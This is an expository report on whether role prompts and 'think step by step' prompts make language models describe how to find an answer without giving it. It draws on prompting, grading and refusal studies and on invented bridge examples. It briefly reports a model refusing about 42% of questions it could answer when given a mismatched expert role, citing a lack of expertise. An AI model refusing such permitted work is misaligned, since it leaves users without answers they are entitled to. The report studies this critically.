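# Why role and step-by-step prompts can make a language model describe a task instead of doing it

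## What does it mean to return a procedure instead of an answer?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a written request, called a prompt. People mostly use these models to get results, such as a date, a total or a translated letter. A reply that explains how to get the requested result but doesn't give it is a procedure-only response. Two popular ways of wording a prompt might each encourage such responses. One gives the model a role, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", and the other asks it to think step by step. This is a hypothesis. No known study measures this exact failure under both kinds of prompt, so most of the evidence comes from work on related questions, such as accuracy and refusals.

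The table below shows four ways to ask what year a little-known bridge opened, with a reply to each. The bridge and the replies are invented.

| Prompt | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Plain: "In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open?" | "Tarnbeck Bridge opened in 1934." |
| With a role: "You are an experienced historian of civil engineering", then the question | "Primary sources are the best guide to small road bridges. Begin with the minutes of the county highways committee, then look for a report of the ceremony in the local paper." |
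| With a request for steps: the question, then "Let's think step by step" | "The county approved the bridge in 1931. Work began the next spring and took two years. The bridge therefore opened in 1934." |
| With both | "Step 1: Identify the authority that built the bridge. Step 2: Search its records for the opening. Step 3: Confirm the year against a map of the period." |

The historian's reply is competent and would help someone who could visit the archive, but it doesn't give the year, which is all the user asked for. The replies that do give a year would be less useful than the historian's directions if the model had no basis for 1934 and made it up. The table only illustrates forms that a reply can take. It isn't evidence of what real models do, and any of the four prompts could produce any of the four replies.

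### The prompt patterns

A prompt pattern is a reusable way of wording a prompt. The term comes from *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The catalogue describes sixteen patterns, each with the core statements that a prompt should make, a sample wording and some notes on consequences. It supports the patterns with examples from ChatGPT in early 2023, not measurements.

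The catalogue's persona pattern has two parts, "Act as persona X" and "Provide outputs that persona X would create". It is based on the idea that users may not know which outputs or details they need, but often know what sort of person they would ask. The second part therefore leaves the choice of output to the model. White and colleagues give the example of a teacher, who might produce assignments, reading lists or lectures, and they advise users to specify if they want something narrower. None of those three outputs directly answers a pupil's question. Other personas leave the model less choice. When ChatGPT was told to act as a Linux terminal, it printed an imaginary file listing, as a terminal would, with no advice on how to list files.

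A later version of the pattern drops the open-ended part. Vanderbilt University's *Prompt Patterns*, a web page that draws on White's own course, gives the two statements as "Act as Persona X" and "Perform task Y". The user now has to name a task, such as "state the year the bridge opened". This report uses "persona prompt" for any instruction that gives the model a role, which includes both versions. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of 58 text-based prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) treat "role prompting" and "persona prompting" as synonyms.

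A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of the task, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Chain-of-thought prompting was originally a few-shot method in which the prompt shows a question, a line of reasoning and the correct answer, then poses a new question. Zero-shot chain-of-thought replaces the examples with a phrase, typically "Let's think step by step", which Schulhoff and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Kojima and colleagues.

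The survey's example of a few-shot prompt shows that a reply should contain both the working and the result. In it, Jack has two baskets of three balls each, and the sample answer multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 balls. The bare phrase is a request for steps with no mention of a result, and this difference matters for procedure-only responses.

### Six kinds of reply

To count procedure-only responses, one has to separate them from everything else a model might return. Six classes are enough for most requests.

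| Class | What the reply contains | Invented reply about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The requested result | "1934." |
| Answer with working | The result and the completed steps that lead to it | "Approved in 1931, begun in 1932, two years' work: 1934." |
| Procedure only | Steps for someone else to carry out, and no result | "Check the minutes of the highways committee." |
| Abstention | An open statement that the reply gives no answer | "I don't know when it opened." |
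| Clarifying question | A question that the user must settle before the model can answer | "Do you mean the road bridge or the footbridge?" |
| Partial result | Part of the result, or a range that contains it | "It opened in the 1930s." |

The classes describe form and leave truth aside. A reply of "1934" is an answer even if the bridge opened in 1951.

Published grading schemes usually have fewer classes and group procedures with other kinds of reply. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their examples of "not attempted" include a plain "I don't know" and a reply telling the user to browse the internet. The instructions for the grading model add a request for more context, and a reply that names one of Barack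 Obama's daughters but expresses uncertainty about the other. The bare reply "Malia", which gives one daughter as if she were the only one, counts as incorrect. Abstentions, procedures, clarifying questions and some partial results therefore all receive the same label. *Cortex* (2026), on storing context in a model's parameters, still uses these three grades for SimpleQA replies.

That single label can cover a lot of replies. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% unattempted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left 1.1%. Those figures don't show whether Claude admitted it didn't know the answer or told the user where to look.

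Another marking scheme, used in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), has no category for procedures. A judging model marked replies to 1,000 questions for refusals, clarifying questions and answers, and a reply could earn more than one mark. A reply that gives only a procedure, strictly judged, earns none. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the judge found answers in 83.1% of replies to unambiguous questions asked without supporting passages, and no refusals or clarifying questions. About 17% of the replies therefore received no mark. The judge also counted only 77.2% of the same replies as pure answers. With no refusals or clarifying questions, the two percentages should match, so its marks are not fully consistent. The unmarked replies may include procedures, vague replies or judging errors.

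### Rules for borderline replies

A coding rule from research on refusals settles many doubtful cases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 16 models respond to harmful requests. Its coders judged whether each reply delivered the specific output the user requested, regardless of how the reply was introduced or how useful it was in other ways. Two people coded 100 replies by this rule and agreed on every one, and a judging model matched the settled labels on 95. For the bridge, a reply counts as an answer if it gives a year, such as 1934, even if it opens with "I can't be certain". It doesn't count if it is introduced as giving the date but then describes the archives instead.

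Li and colleagues also use the label "executed alternative" for a response that withholds the requested output and supplies other guidance or information, as a procedure-only response does. The judging model agreed with people on this label only 83% of the time, which suggests that it is easier to spot a missing result than to identify what replaced it. However, all their requests were harmful, and agreement could be higher or lower on harmless requests, such as questions about bridges.

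Numbered steps in a reply can be working or a procedure, depending on whether the reply carries them out. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in models' reasoning by function, and separates those that carry out a calculation from those that divide the task into sub-steps without computing anything yet. A heading such as "Step 1" is of the second kind. "Find the date of approval and add the construction time" is a procedure. "Approved in 1931, begun a year later, two years' work" is working, but it stops before the year of opening, so the reply is a partial result. A reply that leaves even an easy sum to the reader is not classed as an answer.

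Suppose the user asks for a year and the model replies with a script that would look the bridge up in a heritage database and print the year. If nobody has run the script, this is a procedure-only response, because the user has received more exact instructions but no year. In program-of-thoughts prompting, which Schulhoff and colleagues describe, the model writes code as its reasoning and a separate interpreter runs it to get the final answer. Once the interpreter's output reaches the user, there is an answer with working. If the user asked for a script, the script is the answer, whether or not it has been run. A reply that adds "this prints 1934" when nothing has been run also counts as an answer, though it may be fabricated.

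"Probably 1934" is an answer, but "either 1932 or 1934" is a partial result because it narrows the options without choosing one. Haas and colleagues make the same distinction. Under their rules, a reply may mention several candidates, but it counts as not attempted unless it commits to one. They also don't accept "around 100k" as an answer to a question about an exact number. By the same standard, "about 1934" is a partial result when the question is "what year?".

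**Abstention with directions.** Many replies admit ignorance and then suggest where to look. These are abstentions because they tell the user that the answer is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, also counts an explanation of why the request is unanswerable as part of the abstention. A procedure-only response never admits that the answer is missing, so a hurried reader of the invented historian's reply above might think the date is about to follow. Haas and colleagues found real replies of this sort hard to grade automatically. When asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, one model said it had found no such player in the major databases, guessed at reasons and asked for more details. Because it said it had not found him, its reply is an abstention under the six classes.

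When a model replies with a question, it may be asking for clarification or giving the user a procedure phrased as a question. One of the baseline prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) offers a workable test for telling these apart. It has a model choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining. The model may ask for clarification when the user's question is too ambiguous or incomplete to answer directly and the user can supply what is missing. If the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, it should abstain. A stricter baseline prompt in the same paper allows clarification only if the model can reliably give different answers to at least two readings of the question. The looser prompt is better for sorting replies because a grader can't see what the model knows. "Which Tarnbeck Bridge?" passes the looser test if there are two bridges with that name. "Have you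 tried the county archive?" fails because no reply to it would give the model the year the user asked for.

A reply that fits more than one class goes in the first that applies, in this order: a full result, a partial result, an open admission, a genuine clarifying question. A year followed by advice on checking it is therefore still an answer. A reply is procedure only if it contains steps and none of these four things. A related fact does not count as a partial result. For example, if someone asks for the names of Obama's daughters, a reply that he has two daughters gives none of the names. Replies that are cut off by a length limit or unrelated to the request fall outside the six classes.

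### When a procedure is the right reply

Sometimes the user wants the steps themselves. The historian's reply, almost word for word, would be an answer to "How would I find out when Tarnbeck Bridge opened?" The 2023 catalogue covers such requests with the recipe pattern, in which the user states a goal and the steps already known, and asks the model for the complete sequence with any gaps filled in. Developers also ask for steps as an intermediate product. In least-to-most prompting, another technique in the survey by Schulhoff and colleagues, the model first breaks a problem into sub-problems without solving them, then solves them one by one in response to later prompts. A grader who saw only the first exchange would wrongly record a failure.

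Tutoring is a less obvious case. If a school has set up a model to guide pupils without solving their exercises, a pupil who types "what is the answer to question 4?" should get a hint or a method. The school's instruction is part of the request, so a grader who looks only at the pupil's message will misjudge the reply. An ordinary teacher persona is a weaker reason to withhold an answer, because it gives the model a role but no instruction to keep solutions back.

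Some facts are out of the model's reach, such as a date that exists only in a paper ledger or a price that changed this morning. Directions to the source are then the most useful thing a model can offer, provided the reply also states that the fact is missing. A reply that does both is a good abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty among the default behaviours the company wants from its models. If the reply gives only directions, the user has to work out whether the model lacked the fact or simply did not give it.

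What a model cannot do depends on the system around it as well as on its training. White and colleagues observed in early 2023 that a request for a configuration script might produce a list of files for the user to edit by hand. They instead asked ChatGPT for a program that would make the edits, though the user still had to run it. Systems that can search the web or run code can often take the last step themselves. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their questions when models are allowed to use tools. If a search would find the bridge's opening date, a system with a working search tool should run the search and give the year.

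## Can a role instruction turn an answer into advice?

A persona prompt could have this effect in at least three ways. Some jobs are mostly advising or teaching, so a model in such a role may offer guidance when the user wants a result. Other roles imply ignorance of the subject, so the model may decline to answer. A role may also push replies towards a professional style and make the model worse at recalling facts.

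Two measures help to tell these explanations apart. The answer rate is the share of replies that contain a result of the requested kind, right or wrong. Conditional accuracy is the share of those results that are correct.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Advice | The answer rate falls under advisers and teachers, but not under roles that carry out tasks, such as the Linux terminal. It falls even on questions that the model answers correctly without a role. |
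| Ignorance | The answer rate falls when the role doesn't fit the question, and replies mention a lack of expertise. |
| Style | Conditional accuracy falls, and replies become longer and more formal. The answer rate may stay the same. |

Only the advice explanation leads directly to a response that describes the procedure without giving a result. Ignorance would normally lead the model to abstain, although it might refer the user to another specialist. A loss of recall should produce wrong answers, unless the professional framing dominates the reply so completely that the model leaves out the result.

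None of the studies below counted responses that only described a procedure. Most measured accuracy, so their relevance here depends on how they scored replies that gave no result.

### Roles that improve reasoning

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave ChatGPT roles suited to twelve sets of reasoning problems. For arithmetic, they cast the model as an excellent maths teacher and the user as one of its students. Before asking each question, they inserted an in-character reply, chosen from several the model had produced. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter, where the task is to join the last letters of four words.

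They suggest that a role can act as an implicit request for step-by-step reasoning. Given the names "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" and no role, ChatGPT answered "saznln" without showing any working. When told to act as a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and reached the right answer, "sann". The phrase "Let's think step by step" also raised accuracy on Last Letter, but only to 53.2%. On AQuA, where ChatGPT already showed its working, the phrase made almost no difference, but the role still added about ten points.

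The teachers in the published examples taught and also gave the answer, which counts against a simple version of the advice explanation. But the scores don't show how often a teacher explained the method without giving the answer, because Kong and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the final answer from each reply. They gave the model the question, its own reply and an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", then scored whatever it wrote next. If the first reply had only explained the method, the model could still have done the sum at this point and earned full credit.

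The choice of role also affected accuracy. On AQuA, the model scored 63.8% as a maths teacher, 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as a farmer. As a "math rookie" it scored only 45.3%, well below its score with no role. The rookie result fits a mild form of the ignorance explanation, in which the model answers badly instead of declining, although accuracy alone can't confirm this.

### Roles that make no difference, or do harm

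Gains like these mostly disappear in tests of factual knowledge. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles, from lawyer to grandmother, on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. They tested nine open models, including some from 2024 that were added in a later revision. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points higher when the role came from the same field as the question than when it came from another field.

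The prompts told most of the models to reply with only the option number, so those models couldn't describe how to find the answer. If a model told to act as a lawyer had been free to write at length, it might have given the answer or listed statutes to look up, but this design could not show which.

An average can also hide changes in both directions. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, had models answer each question once with a role and once without. A model named a job suited to each question as the role. On AQuA, the role changed 15.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.78% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only about two points. On Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin ends up heads after a series of moves, 18% went from right to wrong and 4% the other way. Some of these changes may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently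 on different runs.

Llama 3 did worse with a role on 7 of the 12 datasets in the study, although three of those drops were smaller than one percentage point. But GPT-4 rose from 19.8% to 92.8% on Last Letter, a larger gain than ChatGPT's. Kim and colleagues extracted answers in the same way as Kong and colleagues, so their results also don't show when a model described a procedure instead of carrying it out. Graders could find those cases with the paired design if they read the original replies before extracting answers.

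Expert roles did somewhat better in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). Across nine open models and 27 tasks, they helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Details that should have been irrelevant, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more damage, lowering scores by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers used text-matching rules to find the answer in each reply. If a model replied with a procedure instead of an answer, the rules would find no match or pick out an intermediate number, so the reply would most likely count as an error and be indistinguishable from any other wrong answer.

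More recent models don't gain much from expert roles either. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of twelve prompts. Eight prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in some field, three told it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler, and one gave no role.

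No expert role reliably improved accuracy on the science questions. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about nine points with the engineering expert role, but none of the other five models gained significantly from any expert role. The three low-knowledge roles often lowered accuracy, and all of them did so for o4-mini on the science questions. The test included the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out reasoning before they reply even when not asked to. If a role helps mainly by triggering reasoning, as Kong and colleagues proposed, these models have little to gain from one.

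### Roles that imply ignorance

Basil and colleagues also found that a role can stop a model from answering. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as an expert in the wrong field, it refused an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, or about 42%, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. According to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, an article on the research, the model had the knowledge to answer. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that a lawyer and a doctor should both name the same capital of the UK.

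The researchers counted these abstentions but did not separate a bare "I'm not qualified" from a refusal that goes on to recommend a textbook. A refusal can't match the correct option, so any included in the accuracy figures would have counted as errors. Part of the harm from a mismatched role may therefore reflect fewer answers rather than worse knowledge.

Implied ignorance alone doesn't explain the pattern. The young-child role raised the same model's accuracy on the science questions by almost ten points, although a child knows far less physics than an economist. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model. The wording may also have contributed, because their child "thinks they understand the world", which encourages the model to try, whereas the title of economics expert suggests a limit to what the model should discuss.

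Most models don't seem to react as strongly as Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared expert roles in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one, and accuracy improved by only 0.2 percentage points with each step towards the right field. The gap would have been far larger if models given unrelated roles had refused 42% of the time and refusals had counted as errors.

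Social identities can have a similar effect to mismatched jobs. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) read replies from models with assigned identities and found many that declined to answer because of a stereotype. In one, a model in the role of a physically disabled person said that it therefore couldn't do legal research. These abstentions didn't explain all of the drop in accuracy. These were early models, but the refusals from Gemini 2.5 Flash show that a role could still keep a model from answering in 2025.

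Whether a study notices replies that describe a procedure instead of giving an answer depends on how it defines a refusal. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of roles in long conversations, counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly stated that the model was unwilling or unable to help. Any other attempt to address the question counted as an answer, even a digressive one in a character's voice. By that rule, the invented historian who describes the archives has answered the question about the bridge. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of roles and needless refusals, is more useful here because its prompts vary in strictness, and the strictest tell the model to answer only with a label. Comparing strict and loose prompts can show whether a role leads to missing answers mainly when the model has room to write something else.

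### Roles that change the style of a reply

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that roles strengthen what models learn late in training, such as tone and format, but interfere with what they learn early, such as facts. They tested six fairly small models with roles of three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a one-line role and 66.3% with a paragraph-long one.

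On this test, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. Because the models didn't write replies, neither procedure-only responses nor a preference for polished prose can explain the drop.

One result also suggests that the scores partly reflect something other than knowledge. With expert roles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. The role for those questions was a generic helpful assistant, and with the same role the model still scored 68.0% on a set of miscellaneous subjects. The role may have disturbed how the model ranked the option letters, since an instruction to be helpful seems unlikely to have erased its knowledge of social science alone.

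Hu and colleagues suggest that a role switches the model into following instructions when it should be recalling facts, but they don't test this directly. A simpler possible explanation is that the role distracts the model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw accuracy fall after statements about a favourite colour, which have nothing to do with expertise or professional manner.

When Hu and colleagues let the models write, the results were mixed. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered scores for coding by 0.65. Each category has only ten questions, so small differences mean little. The examples suggest that roles made the results more elaborate and that the models still did the task. Asked for an email to a supervisor,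 a model with a writing role wrote a fuller email with a subject line and specific questions, not tips on writing one. We can't tell from the scores how often a model described the task instead of doing it, because such a reply would have been scored like any other and might have scored well.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how roles change written replies. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions with no role, with a general expert role, and with more specific roles that software picked from a list of 38. A second model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced it. The best of the role-picking methods raised expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Overall averages barely changed because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

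Replies with these specific roles were longer and often contained more caveats, technical terms and structured recommendations, much like the tone of the invented historian. However, some of this came from the wording of the roles, which the researchers wrote to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. Accuracy fell only from 4.05 to about 4.00, which is weak evidence of a loss of recall.

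The six qualities did not include whether the reply contained the requested result, so the scores don't reveal procedure-only responses either. Such responses would also be hard to define for these questions, because about three-quarters asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, and most of the rest asked for explanations. Roles did best on the requests for advice, where recommendations are the answer, while replies with no role scored higher on the explanatory questions.

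### Roles whose work is to advise

The open-ended persona pattern in the 2023 catalogue is compatible with the idea that a role instruction can turn an answer into advice. The closest thing to a demonstration is a test on harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick models into harmful replies, Hu and colleagues found that the line "You are a safety monitor" raised the refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. A paragraph-long version, which also told the model to suggest safer alternatives, raised it by 17.7 points, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

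A job title alone was therefore enough to make a model refuse some requests. But refusing dangerous requests is part of a safety monitor's job, so the result may not apply to a role like historian, which gives the model no reason to withhold dates. The benchmark also counted only refusals, not what the model offered instead.

Expert roles seem to suit requests for advice. In *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, Olea, Tucker and colleagues at Vanderbilt, including White, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invent an expert for each question and then answer as that expert. On questions about money and work from Reddit, GPT-4's mean grade rose from 7.22 to 8.12 out of 10. On multiple-choice questions, the invented expert made little difference to GPT-4. The grades measured similarity to a reference answer, and for the Reddit questions that answer was itself advice. A reply that gave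 a procedure could therefore score well on those questions, but it would count as an error on a question with a factual answer. Replies also had to be an option number or one or two sentences long, which left little space for a list of steps.

These results show that roles are good at producing advice when the user wants it. The advice explanation also requires that roles produce advice when the user wants something else. The closest test is the teacher role in the study by Kong and colleagues, where the published replies work through to a result. But those questions were classroom exercises, which maths teachers often work through on the board. A management consultant asked to estimate the size of a market, or a historian asked to date a bridge, might more naturally describe how to find the answer.

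Of the three explanations, ignorance has the best support as a cause of missing answers, because Basil and colleagues counted the refusals, which usually cited the role's lack of expertise. But the effect was strong in only one of their six models, and it produces abstentions rather than procedures. Although roles do change the style of replies, the loss of recall varies a lot between models and may come from distraction. Only the advice explanation would account for an answer becoming a procedure. It is plausible, but no study here gave a model an advisory role, asked for a specific result and counted the replies that lacked it.

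## Can "think step by step" produce steps without a result?

The phrase "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention a result. This hardly mattered in the method that made it popular, because the method used a second prompt to get the answer. Most people who use the phrase now send only one prompt and accept whatever the model returns.

### The two-prompt method

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tried the phrase on twelve sets of reasoning problems. Their main model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered before ChatGPT. Each question went to the model twice:

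1. The first prompt gave the question and then the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model carried on from there and wrote some reasoning.
2. The second prompt repeated all of this and added an unfinished sentence, a step that Kong and colleagues also used in their role-play tests. For questions with five options it was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

A program then took the first number, letter, "yes" or "no" in the model's next output. If the model replied "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375.

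A language model continues a text, and the natural way to continue "the answer is" is with an answer. The second prompt therefore produced a result almost regardless of what the reasoning had achieved. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The prompts without "think step by step" also ended in "The answer is" or something similar, so the model was cued to answer in both conditions. The gains show that the answers improved, but they don't measure how often the model would have given one without that cue.

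The second prompt can hide the fact that the first produced no result, as one published example shows. A box holds nine chocolate bars at $3 each, Wendy sells all but three, and the question is how much money she makes. The model restated the problem, proposed to use algebra and let x stand for the number of bars sold. It had started on their total cost, but hadn't calculated anything, when it reached the length limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). After the second prompt it answered $12, but the right answer is $18. A user who had sent only the first prompt would have seen the start of a method and no amount. The length limit is partly responsible, since the model might have finished the calculation with more tokens.

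Few-shot prompts don't need a second prompt, because each worked example ends with a phrase such as "The answer is 5" and the model copies the pattern. Someone who types "think step by step" into a chat window has neither the examples nor the second prompt. The phrase is also part of the user's request, so the model can respond to it in its own way. Kojima and colleagues put it at the start of the model's answer, which meant the model had to continue from it.

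In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added "think step by step" to prompts that asked GPT-4 for a score. GPT-4 wrote out steps only some of the time. In other replies it gave no reasoning, or gave the score first and the reasons afterwards. The replies the researchers describe suggest that GPT-4 tended to put the result first. Without the second prompt, an answer isn't guaranteed, but a chat model will often give one anyway.

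### What went wrong in the replies

Kojima and colleagues also read samples of the replies to see where the reasoning failed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. They read 50 replies from this test that the program had marked correct and 50 that it had marked wrong. Of the correct ones, 22% contained faulty reasoning, mostly because the model didn't narrow its answer to one option and happened to list the right one first. When asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, it gave a reason for each of the five options and concluded that the answer was "A, B, C, D, or E". The program recorded A and marked it correct.

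Two other replies look much more like procedures. When asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, the model recommended regular exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, and said these would be enough. It didn't choose any of the five options until the second prompt, when it named three, starting with the correct one, exercise. When asked what you should do in the morning before you begin work, it described a routine of stretching, brushing your teeth and eating breakfast. None of these was an option, and the model chose a wrong one after the second prompt.

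These two replies are the closest in the study to procedure-only responses. But both questions ask what to do, so advice is a natural reply with or without the phrase "think step by step". Without the phrase, the same model picked a single option for each question, but only because that prompt also ended in "among A through E, the answer is". A fair test would compare the model's first replies, before any such wording is added.

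The researchers sorted 50 wrong answers from MultiArith in the same way. Most contained logical mistakes, but 20% were classed as "others", which included replies that ran out of space, misunderstood the question or never started reasoning. One question in this category described a queue of 12 people in which 10 leave and 15 more join. The model repeated those facts and concluded that 15 people were in the queue, when the answer is 17. With few-shot prompts, only one of 42 wrong answers fell into this category.

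About a fifth of the replies on MultiArith were wrong, so if the sample is typical, "others" accounts for about 4% of all replies. That figure is not an estimate of how many replies gave only a procedure, because some of the replies in "others" reached a result without the second prompt, and the second prompt may have turned some procedures into correct answers.

The phrase could also make the model keep going after it had reached the answer. In one problem, Adam spends nine tickets worth $9 each on a Ferris wheel. The model correctly calculated that he had spent $81, but then subtracted that from the cost of all his tickets and answered $36. Unnecessary steps like this caused 10% of the sampled errors, against 2.4% with few-shot prompts. On some questions, adding the phrase made PaLM, a Google model in the same study, produce endless line breaks, with no steps or answer.

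### Naming a step and performing it

A step in a worked solution carries out an operation, rather than just naming it as a step in a procedure does. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, needed this distinction to build a tool that detects faulty steps in a model's reasoning. Their prompt to two of the models that solved the problems gave "Multiply 5 by 4, which equals 20" as a good step and "Multiply 5 by 4" as a bad one, because the second has no result. It also told the models to avoid "meta-descriptions of the reasoning process" and to finish with a line for the answer. Ni and colleagues report that the models followed the format reliably, but not how often they would have written bare instructions without the rule.

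The invented replies below answer one arithmetic question and one factual question in both ways.

| Question | Steps that name the operation | Steps that perform it |
|---|---|---|
| A toll bridge charges £3 for a car and £5 for a lorry. How much does it collect from 14 cars and 6 lorries? | "Multiply the number of cars by the car toll. Do the same for the lorries. Add the two amounts." | "14 cars at £3 is £42. 6 lorries at £5 is £30. £42 plus £30 is £72." |
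| Who was the British monarch when the Forth Bridge opened? | "Find the year in which the bridge opened. Check who was on the throne that year." | "The bridge opened in 1890. Victoria reigned from 1837 to 1901. The monarch was Victoria." |

The steps in the middle column are sound, and someone who followed them would get the right answer, but they add no facts or figures to the question. The steps in the right column add £42, £30, 1890 and the dates of Victoria's reign. A grader can therefore check a step by looking for a new fact or figure in it.

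The difference probably also affects whether the model gets the answer right. A model writes its reply one token at a time, basing each token on the question and everything it has written so far. Once "£42" and "£30" are in the text, it only has to add them. If the text contains only "multiply the number of cars by the car toll", the model still has to do two multiplications and an addition when it states the total. Naming the steps would then give it little of the help that step-by-step reasoning is supposed to provide.

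The two questions also differ in how much information they provide. The toll question gives all the numbers needed, so a model that can describe the calculation can usually do it, at least when the calculation is short. The other question doesn't give the year the Forth Bridge opened, 1890, so the model must recall it or look it up. If it can do neither, it can still write "Find the year in which the bridge opened" without risking a wrong date.

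Checking the steps for errors won't necessarily reveal that the result is missing. When Ni and colleagues had a model grade the steps of reasoning models, they told it not to count redundant or uninformative steps as wrong. "Multiply 5 by 4" would pass under that rule, so a reply could get a perfect score for its steps and still lack the result.

Some prompts come closer than others to asking only for a list of steps. Kojima and colleagues also tried "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which asks for a breakdown of the problem. Accuracy on MultiArith was 72.2%, against 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". Because a second prompt then asked for the final answer, these scores don't show whether the model only listed the steps at first. Plan-and-Solve prompting, a later method, asks the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

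### How often answers go missing

The best figures on missing answers come from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024; "CoT" means chain-of-thought). They gave 14 models a range of tests, prompting them once to answer immediately and once to reason first, and used software to find the answer in each reply. They published the share of replies in which the software found none. The averages below weight the 27 sets of questions in those results equally.

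| Replies with no answer that the software could find | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all 14 models | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Average for Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Average for GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Highest rate for one model on one set | 15.2% | 15.0% |

Sprague and colleagues state that no model was above 15% in either setting, which is right apart from that one direct result of 15.2%. The overall averages are almost the same, so asking for steps did not cause a large loss of answers. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost more answers when it reasoned first, especially on hard science and maths questions, while GPT-4o lost fewer.

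When software finds no answer, the reply may still contain one, perhaps in an unexpected format. The model may also have refused, run out of space or named two options. Some replies to the direct prompts also lacked a detectable answer, and most of these were too short to describe a procedure. The figures therefore don't count procedure-only responses. They don't set a firm upper limit either, because software can miss such a response by mistaking a number in the procedure for the answer.

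They are also lower than an ordinary user might see, because Sprague and colleagues changed their prompts to reduce them and adapted the software to each model and set of questions. That was sensible for a study of accuracy, but it removed some of the failures that matter here. Most of the questions also had short or multiple-choice answers, which made the expected form of the result clear.

One set, BiGGen Bench, calls for free-form replies and is closer to everyday requests. In the step-by-step version, the models had to plan the reply before writing it, and only the reply went to the judging model. For Qwen 2 72B, the software failed to find a reply 9.5% of the time, up from 1.0% with the direct prompt. Some of those outputs may have contained only a plan, or the model may have written the reply but labelled it wrongly. For most of the other models the rate was 0.5% or less, so asking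 for a plan doesn't generally stop a model from producing the result.

The accuracy results are also evidence against the idea that asking for steps makes a model describe a task instead of doing it. Sprague and colleagues separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, meaning solving the equations, and found that step-by-step prompts helped mainly with execution. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.5% to 85.4%, which the model couldn't have achieved by merely listing operations.

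Asking for steps helped mostly in maths and formal logic. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. A factual question, such as what year a bridge opened, involves little calculation, so asking for steps is less likely to improve the answer. The model may have nothing to put in the steps except advice on how to look up the year.

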